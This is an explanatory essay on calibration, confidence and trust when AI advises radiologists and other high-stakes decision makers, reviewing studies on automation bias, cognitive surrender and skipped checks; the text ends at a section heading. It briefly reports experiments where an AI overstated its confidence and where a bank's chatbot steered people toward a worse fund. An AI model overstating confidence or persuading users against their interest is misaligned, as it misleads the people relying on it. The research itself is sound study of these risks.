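# Calibration and Confidence as Design Goals for AI in High-Stakes Decisions

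## Confidence, accuracy, calibration and trust

Artificial intelligence (AI) now advises people whose mistakes can have serious consequences, such as radiologists, pilots and military commanders. When the AI only advises, a person weighs its output against their own judgment and makes the final decision, called the *joint decision*. The share of joint decisions that are correct is the *joint accuracy*.

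The designer of such a system can try to make its user feel sure of the joint decision, or only as sure as the evidence warrants. These aims are much the same for a user who is nearly always right, but they can differ for everyone else. Explaining how they differ requires careful use of "confidence" and "trust", which people use for several different quantities in everyday speech.

### One X-ray, four quantities

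A radiologist checking a chest X-ray for a pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse, might first look at the image alone and put the chance of a pneumothorax at 70%. Her *self-confidence*, the estimate that her own unaided judgment is right, is then 70%. The AI's output is "no pneumothorax" with a probability of 90%, which is the *AI confidence*. Her *trust* in the AI is how far she expects it to be right on an image like this one. This may differ from the AI confidence, for example if she knows that the program tends to miss small pneumothoraces. She sides with the AI, reports no pneumothorax, and gives that report a 75% chance of being correct, which is her *joint confidence*.

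| Quantity | In the example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 70% that there is a pneumothorax | How often her unaided readings are right |
| AI confidence | 90% that there is none | How often the AI is right when its output carries 90% |
| Trust in the AI | How far she expects it to be right on this kind of image | How reliable the AI is on this kind of image |
| Joint confidence | 75% that the final report is right | Joint accuracy |

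An AI's probabilities can match its own error rate exactly while the doctor who reads them becomes far too confident in the joint decision, because the accuracy of that decision depends on how she uses the advice. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, junior doctors working alone diagnosed 87.5% of the children correctly. After seeing the AI's output, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a correct one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points.

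AI assistance sometimes improves accuracy only slightly. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists gave probabilities for findings such as pneumothorax and rib fracture on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. Martin counted any probability above 50% as a decision that the finding was present. Confidence was the probability of the chosen answer, so a 20% chance of a fracture became "no fracture" with 80% confidence. Measured against the average opinion of five expert radiologists, accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. If AI had made a typical participant five percentage points more confident, the accuracy gain would have justified only about half a point of that increase. The rest would have been justified only if she had been underconfident without AI.

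An AI can also state its confidence in individual parts of its output, rather than give a single number for a whole case. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) presents a method for training a model to write a radiology report and state its confidence in either the whole report or each sentence. With sentence-level confidence, the doctor can see which sentences to check.

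### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. If a radiologist states 80% confidence in each of fifty readings, forty should be correct. If only thirty are, she is overconfident by twenty points at that level, and if forty-eight are, she is underconfident. A single case can't show whether she is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated person who says 80% should be wrong one time in five.

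A quicker check is net confidence, Martin's term for average confidence minus average accuracy over all cases. It can mislead because a doctor who is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones may have a net confidence of zero.

Calibration alone also doesn't make predictions useful. If one in ten patients at a clinic has pneumonia, a doctor who declares every patient free of it with 90% confidence is calibrated, because she is right nine times in ten, but she misses every case. Similarly, a weather forecaster who always states the base rate, the long-run frequency of rain, is calibrated but can't tell a wet day from a dry one.

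Both lack *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. (Papers also call it resolution or metacognitive sensitivity, and statisticians have separate formulas for it and for calibration.) In *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors*, for example, two radiologists reading MRI scans were right in 25 of 26 readings (96%) when they used their firmest rating, and in 49 of 74 (66%) when they called a case equivocal or only probable. A surgeon could act on that difference, and it remained when the radiologists also had contrast images and the output of a machine-learning model (94% against 63%), although the samples are small.

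Confidence scores can also discriminate between right and wrong answers without being calibrated. If a doctor gave 99% confidence to every correct diagnosis and 90% to every wrong one, a colleague who knew this could pick out all her errors, but a patient who heard "90%" would be badly misinformed, because every diagnosis she gave at that level would be wrong.

### Calibrated trust in human-factors research

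The idea that trust should match a machine's abilities predates today's AI. It comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) credits it to work by Muir in 1987. Muir started from what psychologists knew about trust between people. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), summarises her theory that operators would trust a machine that was predictable and dependable and that inspired faith in how it would behave in unknown situations.

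Parasuraman and Riley, writing ten years after Muir, named three ways people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. The term doesn't imply bad intent. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing automation. They blame much of it on false alarms, which are common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly on 1% of normal flights. If one flight in a thousand has a fault, about ten alarms in eleven are false, so a crew has good reason to stop listening. *Abuse* is automating a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Designers and managers are responsible for it, and it can produce both misuse and disuse.

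Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse as ignoring an aid when relying on it would have served the person better, and misuse, or excessive reliance, as relying on it when ignoring it would have been better. Their report also shows how readily people shift between the two. In one experiment, students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a soldier was present. They saw a detection program's answer before giving their own. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the program was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and this pattern was the same whether the program was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. In other experiments, students gave their own answer first. Afterwards they chose whether their own answers or the program's would earn them cafeteria coupons, and of those who had learned that the program was far more accurate, 81% still chose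 their own. The experiments differed in more than the order of presentation, because these students showed their reliance through a single choice at the end rather than through 200 quick judgments. Still, it is hard to argue from these results that people simply trust machines too much or too little.

The psychologists Mosier and Skitka coined the term *automation bias* for the first pattern, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. Researchers who study AI advice now mostly use the terms *over-reliance* and *under-reliance* for what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse.

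In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See turned these observations into a design goal. They begin with accidents such as that of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned and let the ship drift until it ran aground. They contrast these with paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They add that with appropriate trust, a person and a machine can perform better together than either does alone, which AI researchers call *complementarity*.

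In their account, trust is an attitude and *reliance* is a behaviour. Trust is the user's expectation that the machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. It influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may rely on a program they doubt because they have too much else to do. How often doctors follow an AI is therefore poor evidence of how much they trust it.

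Lee and See describe the fit between trust and the machine in three respects:

- *Calibration* is whether the level of trust matches the machine's capability. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.
- *Resolution* is whether trust changes enough when capability does. If a machine goes from excellent to poor and the user's trust barely moves, resolution is low.
- *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right part at the right moment. Functional specificity concerns particular components or modes: in experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller left trust in similar, independent controllers intact. Temporal specificity concerns changes over time and between situations.

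A Swedish breast radiologist quoted in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* describes situational trust in AI assessments, fairly high on easy cases and fairly low when the breast tissue is difficult. In the same survey, 53.2% of radiologists would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, but this figure does not distinguish between easy and difficult cases.

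*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* clearly illustrates resolution. In the study, 20 residents rated their confidence in an AI's estimates for breast images. Among advanced residents, the median rating was 5 when the AI was right and 1 when it was wrong. Among beginners, it fell only from 4 to 3, and they were much more likely to accept the AI's errors. The ratings can't establish calibration in the strict sense, because a 4 on a rating scale doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of correct answers. The practical test of trust is therefore usually whether it rises and falls with the AI's reliability in the case at hand, which is what *calibrated trust* means.

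### Two design goals

An interface meets the *confidence goal* to the extent that its users are confident, satisfied, or willing to adopt it. It meets the *calibration goal* to the extent that users' confidence matches their results. Over many cases, joint confidence should equal joint accuracy, and it should be higher for correct decisions than for incorrect ones.

Developers of medical AI often present evidence of the first kind. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that writes out its reasoning about an X-ray. It lists increased confidence among the benefits for expert radiologists, along with easier auditing of errors and faster reports. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which covers the group's later model for CT scans, reports favourable confidence ratings from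 a preliminary study and a 50% cut in the average time that radiologists said they needed. The developers also want both models to show where uncertainty remains, so reassurance is not their only aim. But a confidence rating alone doesn't show whether the radiologists felt surer because they were right more often.

Confidence has some merit as a design goal, because a good tool doesn't help if people are afraid to use it, as the paper mills found. It is also easy to measure with one question at the end of a session, whereas checking calibration takes many cases with known answers. But designers can raise confidence in ways unrelated to accuracy. Lee and See cite studies in which cool colours, a balanced layout or a formal photograph of the author made people more trusting.

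An AI tool can raise its users' confidence without clearly improving their calibration. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026), six students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists looked for early decay on 369 tooth surfaces, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with an AI's markings. Confidence rose in all three groups, for wrong answers as well as right ones, but only the students became significantly more accurate. The radiologists went from finding 78% of the lesions to finding 70%, which brought them closer to the AI, which found 55% on its own and rarely raised a false alarm. Among students and general dentists, confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, so it is hard to call the tool a success on calibration even for the students. With only six people in each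 group, the study could easily have missed real changes in the experts' overall accuracy.

A model's confidence can also fall while becoming a better guide to whether its answers are right. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists and an AI model each gave answers with and without the other's support. Alone, the model had slightly higher mean confidence in its wrong answers (10.00) than in its right ones (9.81). With a radiologist's input, those figures fell to 6.67 and 8.44, which would look like a setback if the model were scored by its confidence. Across radiologists and model together, the gap in accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence answers widened from about 16 to 33 percentage points. The paper calls that gap calibration, but it measures discrimination.

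### What makes a decision high-stakes

The obvious mark of a high-stakes decision is how much harm an error can do. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* reserves the term high-criticality for work in which failure can be catastrophic in lives, money or both. A mismatch between confidence and accuracy matters far more in such work than in choosing a film, because people act on their confidence. A radiologist who feels sure signs the report, while one who has doubts orders another scan or calls a colleague, so misplaced confidence removes the check that would have caught the error.

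High-stakes decisions also tend to leave someone answerable for the outcome. The radiologist signs for the joint decision, whatever the AI's output was, so she needs to know how likely the joint decision is to be right. A well-calibrated percentage on the AI's own answer is useful to her only insofar as it helps her estimate that.

People can learn to correct for an AI whose stated confidence runs too high or too low, but they need feedback, which often comes late or never. *Learning to Trust* (2026) finds that people have a substantial capacity for this and describes it as reinforcement learning, in which they adjust after seeing outcomes. A radiologist, however, may not hear about a missed tumour for years. Even researchers struggle to get the true answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, by Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026),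 ten residents reassessed mammograms with AI output beside them. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, more often upwards than downwards, and came somewhat closer to the consensus of two experts. The comparison did not include biopsy results, so it cannot show how often the residents were right about cancer when their confidence rose. Martin and the dental researchers also relied on expert panels.

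In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibrating trust assumes that someone can tell which outputs were correct, that the standard for correctness stays fixed while the person works with the AI, and that the options and goals are settled in advance. They accept the approach for well-defined problems but object to its spread to other kinds. Whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax is a well-defined problem. But when a commander must work out what the objective should be, with an AI that may change their mind about it along the way, there is no established correct answer against which anyone could check the commander's confidence.

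## What happens when assistance makes users more confident

### The case for reassurance

The best argument for making users feel sure is that people give up on useful algorithms too easily. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past students had done, using application details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. To begin with, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the students' true results. Others saw only their own forecasts with the results, both sets, or neither set. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, with a dollar for each forecast close to the truth.

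The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments, but people who had seen it forecast were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who tries a different route and arrives late will forgive herself, but she may stop using a satnav that recommends the same route. Pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.

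The problem persists despite better technology. In July 2026, the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reported on a study of how people combine advice with their own judgment. It concluded that people use good advice less than they could.

These results suggest that honesty about an AI's errors isn't enough to help people choose well. Participants who saw the model's record chose worse than those who hadn't, even though they had better information. But the results don't imply that users should feel surer than the evidence justifies. The model's record was a good reason to choose it, so people whose trust matched that record would have chosen it. Here, more trust in the model would serve both confidence and calibration. The two goals diverge only once users trust the model as much as its accuracy warrants.

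### When following the AI more often helps

The adoption argument goes further than this, because it can justify reassurance even when the user learns nothing from it. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and its user in 75%, and she can't tell which cases either of them gets right. If she follows the AI in a share *f* of cases and her own judgment in the rest, then

joint accuracy = *f* × 0.90 + (1 − *f*) × 0.75.

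Following the AI 60% of the time gives an accuracy of 0.54 + 0.30, or 84%, and always following it gives 90%. In a hospital that reads ten thousand scans a year, the difference is 600 errors. Every ten-point rise in *f* adds one and a half points of accuracy, whatever causes the rise. A soothing colour scheme would improve her accuracy as much as a statistical report if it raised *f* by the same amount. Some experiments have found that people made better decisions when an AI overstated its confidence.

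The argument depends on the AI being more accurate than the user, which can vary from place to place. Suppose another hospital, with different scanners and patients, installs the same program, and it is right only 65% of the time there. A user who always follows it is then right 65% of the time, one who follows it in 60% of cases is right 69% of the time, and one who ignores it is right 75% of the time. The reassurance that raised accuracy by six points at the first hospital lowers it by four at the second, and no one could detect the difference from how sure the users feel.

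It also depends on the user being unable to tell good advice from bad. Suppose each case has two possible answers and the errors of the user and the AI are unrelated. At the first hospital, they will disagree on 30% of cases, and the AI will be right in three quarters of those. A user who always knew which of them to believe would be right in 97.5% of cases, compared with 90% if she deferred every time. Nobody has perfect judgment, but a user who can sometimes tell when the AI is wrong may lose accuracy if reassurance persuades her to stop using her judgment.

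*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment on lie detection with results like those at the second hospital. Participants who relied on a low-quality AI adviser without knowing its quality detected the truth less often than they could on their own. Their performance recovered once they learned how effective the adviser was. A high-quality adviser improved their results whether or not they knew its quality.

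This seems to conflict with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants made worse choices after seeing how the model performed. The results may differ because Bhattacharya's participants learned how effective the adviser was, while Dietvorst's participants, who played admissions officers, saw individual forecasts turn out wrong. Seeing a single vivid error may reduce trust more than learning an error rate, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

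Not every kind of disclosure helps. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of best choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and cut that share by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. It was just as influential when the experimenters presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. At least across these two experiments, warning people about an adviser's motives apparently helped them less than telling them how often an adviser is right.

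### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that tend to have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which hidden instructions made right on some questions and wrong on others. Those with access consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first of three experiments, compared with working alone, having the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when they were wrong.

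Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberate thought. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over a specific task but stays in charge of the reasoning. People who used the chatbot also became more confident, even after errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people received payment and feedback on each question. It was stronger among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less and scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

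The same figures also lend some support to the adoption argument. If the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 held for any mix of right and wrong answers, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy whenever it was right on more than 37.5% of questions (the point at which 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15). Most AI products would exceed that rate on puzzles like these. A person can therefore get more answers right by surrendering to an AI. But she loses the ability to notice when she shouldn't, and how much that matters depends on how much harm an unnoticed error does.

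### What a skipped check costs

Suppose a check, such as a radiologist's second scan or a pilot's look at another instrument, costs *c* and is certain to catch an error that would otherwise cost *L*. A user who gives her decision a probability *p* of being right expects the check to save (1 − *p*) × *L*, so it is worth making when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

If a check takes 1 unit of effort and an error does 20 units of harm, a user should check whenever her confidence is below 95%. Suppose she feels 97% sure. She expects the check to prevent 0.03 × 20, or 0.6 units of harm, which is less than the effort it takes, so she skips it. If she is right only 80% of the time in cases like this one, the check would prevent 0.20 × 20, or 4 units of harm on average. Skipping it therefore leaves her 3 units worse off on average, and she will keep skipping it in such cases as long as she feels that sure.

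Underconfidence also does harm. A user who is right 98% of the time but feels only 90% sure spends 1 unit on a check that saves her 0.4 on average. However unfounded her doubts are, she can't lose more than the 1 unit she spends on each check. An overconfident user can lose as much as 19 units per case by skipping the check, if she is always wrong. This difference grows as the loss from an error increases relative to what the check uses up, and it is the main reason for designers of high-stakes systems to worry more about overconfidence than underconfidence.

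Still, overconfidence doesn't always do harm. If an error did only 4 units of harm, the threshold would be 75%, and the user would be right to skip the check whether her chance of being correct was 80% or 97%. If an error did 100 units of harm, the threshold would be 99%, and she would check despite feeling 97% sure. Her 17 points of excess confidence do no harm in either case because they don't carry her across the threshold. A given amount of overconfidence therefore doesn't always get more dangerous as the stakes rise, because users who take the stakes into account demand more certainty before they act. The exception is a user who feels completely certain, since for her (1 − *p*) is zero and no stakes are high enough to make a check seem worthwhile.

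Real checks miss some errors. A check that catches half of them is worth half as much, which lowers the threshold in the first example from 95% to 90%. Such a check would still have been worth 2 units to the user who was right 80% of the time.

The rule also shows the value of discrimination, the ability to tell good decisions from bad ones. Suppose a user knows she is right 80% of the time but can't tell which decisions are wrong. She should check every case, for a loss of 1 unit per case, because checking none would lose an average of 4. If she could sort her cases into two equal piles, and was right 99% of the time in the first and 61% in the second, she would need to check only the second. Her average loss per case would then be 0.6 units, with 0.5 from checking and 0.1 from the rare errors in the first pile. An AI that made her equally sure of every case would remove that saving, even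 if her average confidence still matched her accuracy.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who isn't sure can also decline to answer and leave the question to somebody better placed. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but it is the main subject of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked each participant six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline any question. Some participants had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that was almost always wrong on these questions. The researchers wanted bad advice because following good advice is usually sensible, so with a reliable AI they could not have told whether people who stopped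 declining were being careless or just efficient.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. About a tenth of the requests to the model had failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the second and third experiments in the table below, the screen showed these terms at every question. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

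| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Terms stated once | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Terms repeated | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Terms repeated | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

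Access to AI made people answer more questions and get fewer right. Across the groups with no money at stake, the share correct fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some participants must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Marcoccia and colleagues find this surprising because people typically give too little weight to advice from others.

Only the first of the three money experiments measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and were 28% correct, while people with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and were 10% correct. The ratings weren't probabilities, so they can only be roughly compared with accuracy.

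This confidence cost participants money. A wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, so answering paid only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants who could use AI with money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5, so they must usually have expected to gain by answering. They were right on 17% of questions, declined 2% and were wrong on about 81%, so they lost roughly 6 cents a question. Those without AI lost about 1 cent a question. Their average confidence of 37.7 suggests that they should also have declined more often, but they came much closer to declining as often as they should have.

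Money helped a little. It made people ask for advice less often, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in one experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the next. With AI available, it raised the share of correct answers by between five and seven points in all three experiments. It also made people with AI decline more often in the two later experiments, though still far less often than people without it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken money's effect on declining but found no sign of this. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their capacity to use it. That is a fair reading, but the stakes were 10 cents, so it is hard to say how a surgeon or an air traffic controller would respond to the risks they face.

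Marcoccia and colleagues chose both the questions and the model to produce errors, so they could isolate how people behave when an AI's answers are wrong. The results therefore don't show how often current AI errs. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether people would be as likely to stop declining if the advice were usually correct.

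There is also a more charitable explanation of the participants' confidence. Someone who finds that chatbots are mostly right might reasonably start out 76% sure of the next answer, and the experiment did not warn her that this model was different. Her trust may have been about right for AI as a whole, but she mistakenly applied it to obscure visual details that people seldom write down, on which a model trained largely on online text is likely to guess. In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of specificity. It would also explain why the effect was so large, since a model's fluent answer about a turtle's colour looks the same whether it is based on its training data or made up.

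### How many did you get right?

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) ran a less artificial test, in which people used an AI that was right more often than not. They reported it in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, which *Computers in Human Behavior* published in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the first study, 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window beside the problems. Participants had to send GPT-4o at least one message for each one, and afterwards estimated how many problems they had answered correctly.

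Participants using the AI solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. The AI alone averaged 13.65, and an earlier sample of 3,543 people working without AI averaged 9.45. So the AI improved people's performance considerably, but they still did slightly worse on average than the AI alone. When asked how they had used it, about 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Participants also overestimated the AI, guessing that it would have solved nearly 18 problems by itself.

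The second study suggests that AI did not make these people overconfident. It had its own comparison group without AI, and it promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | Solved | Estimated | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |
| With AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |

In the second study, people overestimated their scores by almost four problems whether or not they had AI. The AI raised the average score by 3.60 and the average estimate by 3.51, so confidence rose about as much as performance. The first study found more overestimation with AI, but it compared its participants with an earlier sample. The second study's comparison is more reliable because both groups worked under the same conditions.

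More worryingly, participants' confidence in single answers was a poor guide to whether those answers were right. In the first study, their average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, confidence was higher for the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no guide at all. A lawyer who worked like this would have little idea which of her conclusions to check. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were slightly more confident and slightly worse at estimating their scores.

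GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and current models reason much better. A stronger model would change the averages first. Suppose it solved 19 of the 20 problems and people kept copying its answers. Someone who estimated a score of 17 would now be underconfident, though no better at judging her work. A researcher who looked only at average confidence and accuracy might report that overconfidence had shrunk or reversed.

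Checking would also become less worthwhile. Suppose the model is 95% accurate and an error is 20 times as bad as the effort of a check. The expected benefit of a check then exactly equals the effort, so a user who can't tell the one wrong answer from the nineteen right ones gains nothing by checking them all. She would gain a lot from knowing which answer was doubtful, but nothing in the study suggests that a more accurate model would help her identify it, and with fewer errors to learn from she might get worse at spotting them. She would still be much better off with the stronger model for most purposes. But each remaining error would be no easier to spot, and one error in twenty answers is far too many when an error is thousands of times as bad as the effort of a check.

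### Borrowed self-confidence

An AI can also change how sure people are of their own unaided judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and gave their confidence each time. In the middle stage, they stated their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of the cases in that stage, and its average stated confidence was also about 80%, so it was close to perfectly calibrated. Without its help, participants were right 64% of the time.

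Participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's 80% confidence during the middle stage and stayed closer to it in the last stage, when they no longer had the AI. Some people who had started above 80% became less confident, and some who had started below it became more confident, so the AI didn't simply raise everyone's confidence. Their accuracy didn't change. It made no difference whether the AI advised them, acted as an equal partner or made the final decision while they watched.

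For most people, the shift was in the wrong direction. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took them further from their own accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the shift was an improvement for them. At the start, more accurate participants had been slightly more confident than others. That link was no longer detectable once the AI appeared, and it didn't return in the last stage.

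An AI can therefore be well calibrated and still worsen the calibration of the person using it. Its 80% confidence applied to its own answers, but people seem to have applied it partly to theirs. When the AI served as an adviser, the average gap between people's confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 points for their first answers to 3.0 points for their final ones. Borrowing the AI's confidence may be quite reasonable for the joint decision, since the final decision agreed with the AI in 88% of cases and joint accuracy therefore can't have been very far from the AI's own. It becomes a problem when people have to work alone and are still as confident as the AI was.

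In Li and colleagues' experiment, among participants who had the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected its correct advice more often, and their joint decisions were less accurate. They also followed its wrong advice slightly less often. Li and colleagues attribute both results to excess self-confidence, since people who feel sure of their own answers stick to them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites another experiment, with 249 people, in which those who overrated their own competence also used the AI too little. Designers who want people to adopt a tool should therefore consider whether it raises users' confidence in the AI or in themselves. More confidence in the AI will tend to increase its use, but more self-confidence may reduce it, and an interface that makes people feel generally capable could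 have either effect.

Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the AI's influence on participants' self-confidence. Among those who received feedback, self-confidence was not detectably closer to the AI's confidence in the last stage than at the start. This is encouraging for tasks with quick feedback, such as weather forecasting, but less so for cancer screening, where feedback is slower.

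The experiment has two weaknesses. Every participant saw the AI, so there was no control group to show how self-confidence would have changed over 120 predictions without it. The AI's average confidence was also the same for everyone, so the experiment doesn't prove that an AI averaging 60% confidence would have pulled people towards 60%.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In their second study, they randomly assigned 300 participants to receive AI advice or no advice. Those who received it became more confident both in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had removed one key planning step from the advice, and people who relied on it wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information. Their longer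 plans probably seemed better to them. The study measured confidence only with a rating from 1 to 7, but reading an incomplete plan seems unlikely to make someone a better planner.

### When advice lowers confidence

AI advice doesn't always make people more confident. In an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026, participants were less confident after receiving conflicting advice. Salvador (2026) describes the procedure in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. Each of 440 participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. They then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence in that prediction. Next, the researchers showed them an estimate that supposedly came from an AI but was set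 above or below their own, and they made a final prediction.

People were less confident after receiving the advice, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it and kept their original answer.

The study also found that doubt was useful to some people. Among those whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide. But the study had no group without advice, so the fall in confidence might have had other causes, such as being asked to think about the same prediction twice.

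*Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) reports a similar result from a study of perceptual judgments in the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness*. People were less confident when they believed they were working with a machine, even when they were right. Confidence was also a better predictor of whether people would change their minds than accuracy or task difficulty was. If so, a loss of confidence could lead someone to abandon a correct answer, which is the opposite danger from skipping a check.

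These findings are easier to reconcile with the earlier ones than they seem, because good advice should sometimes lower confidence. In the earlier example, the user is right 75% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, with two possible answers and unrelated errors. When they agree, the chance that they are right is about 96%, so her confidence should rise by 21 points. When they disagree, the chance that her own answer is right falls to 25%, so she should switch to the AI's answer but be only 75% sure of it.

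Even the weaker AI, with its accuracy of 65%, should affect her confidence. If it agrees with her, she should be about 85% sure. If it disagrees, she should keep her own answer but lower her confidence in it from 75% to about 62%. So a participant who rejects an AI's advice and feels less sure afterwards may be reasoning well. (In Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment the advice contained no information about the other player, but the participants had no way of knowing that.)

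Whether an AI raises or lowers confidence on average will then depend partly on how often it agrees with its user. When Li and colleagues' AI served as an adviser, participants' first answers matched its advice in 69% of cases. Soleimanof and Neufeld designed their study so that the AI always disagreed with the participant. On the film questions, many participants had no firm answer of their own, and nobody had to commit to one before seeing the AI's. A wrong answer from the AI therefore often didn't contradict one they already held, which may be why it left them so confident.

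## The confidence an AI states and how people respond

How confident people feel after taking an AI's advice depends partly on how confident the AI seemed. A single system can give conflicting impressions of its confidence, because those impressions may come from its internal calculations, a percentage it produces on request or the tone of its writing.

### Where AI confidence comes from

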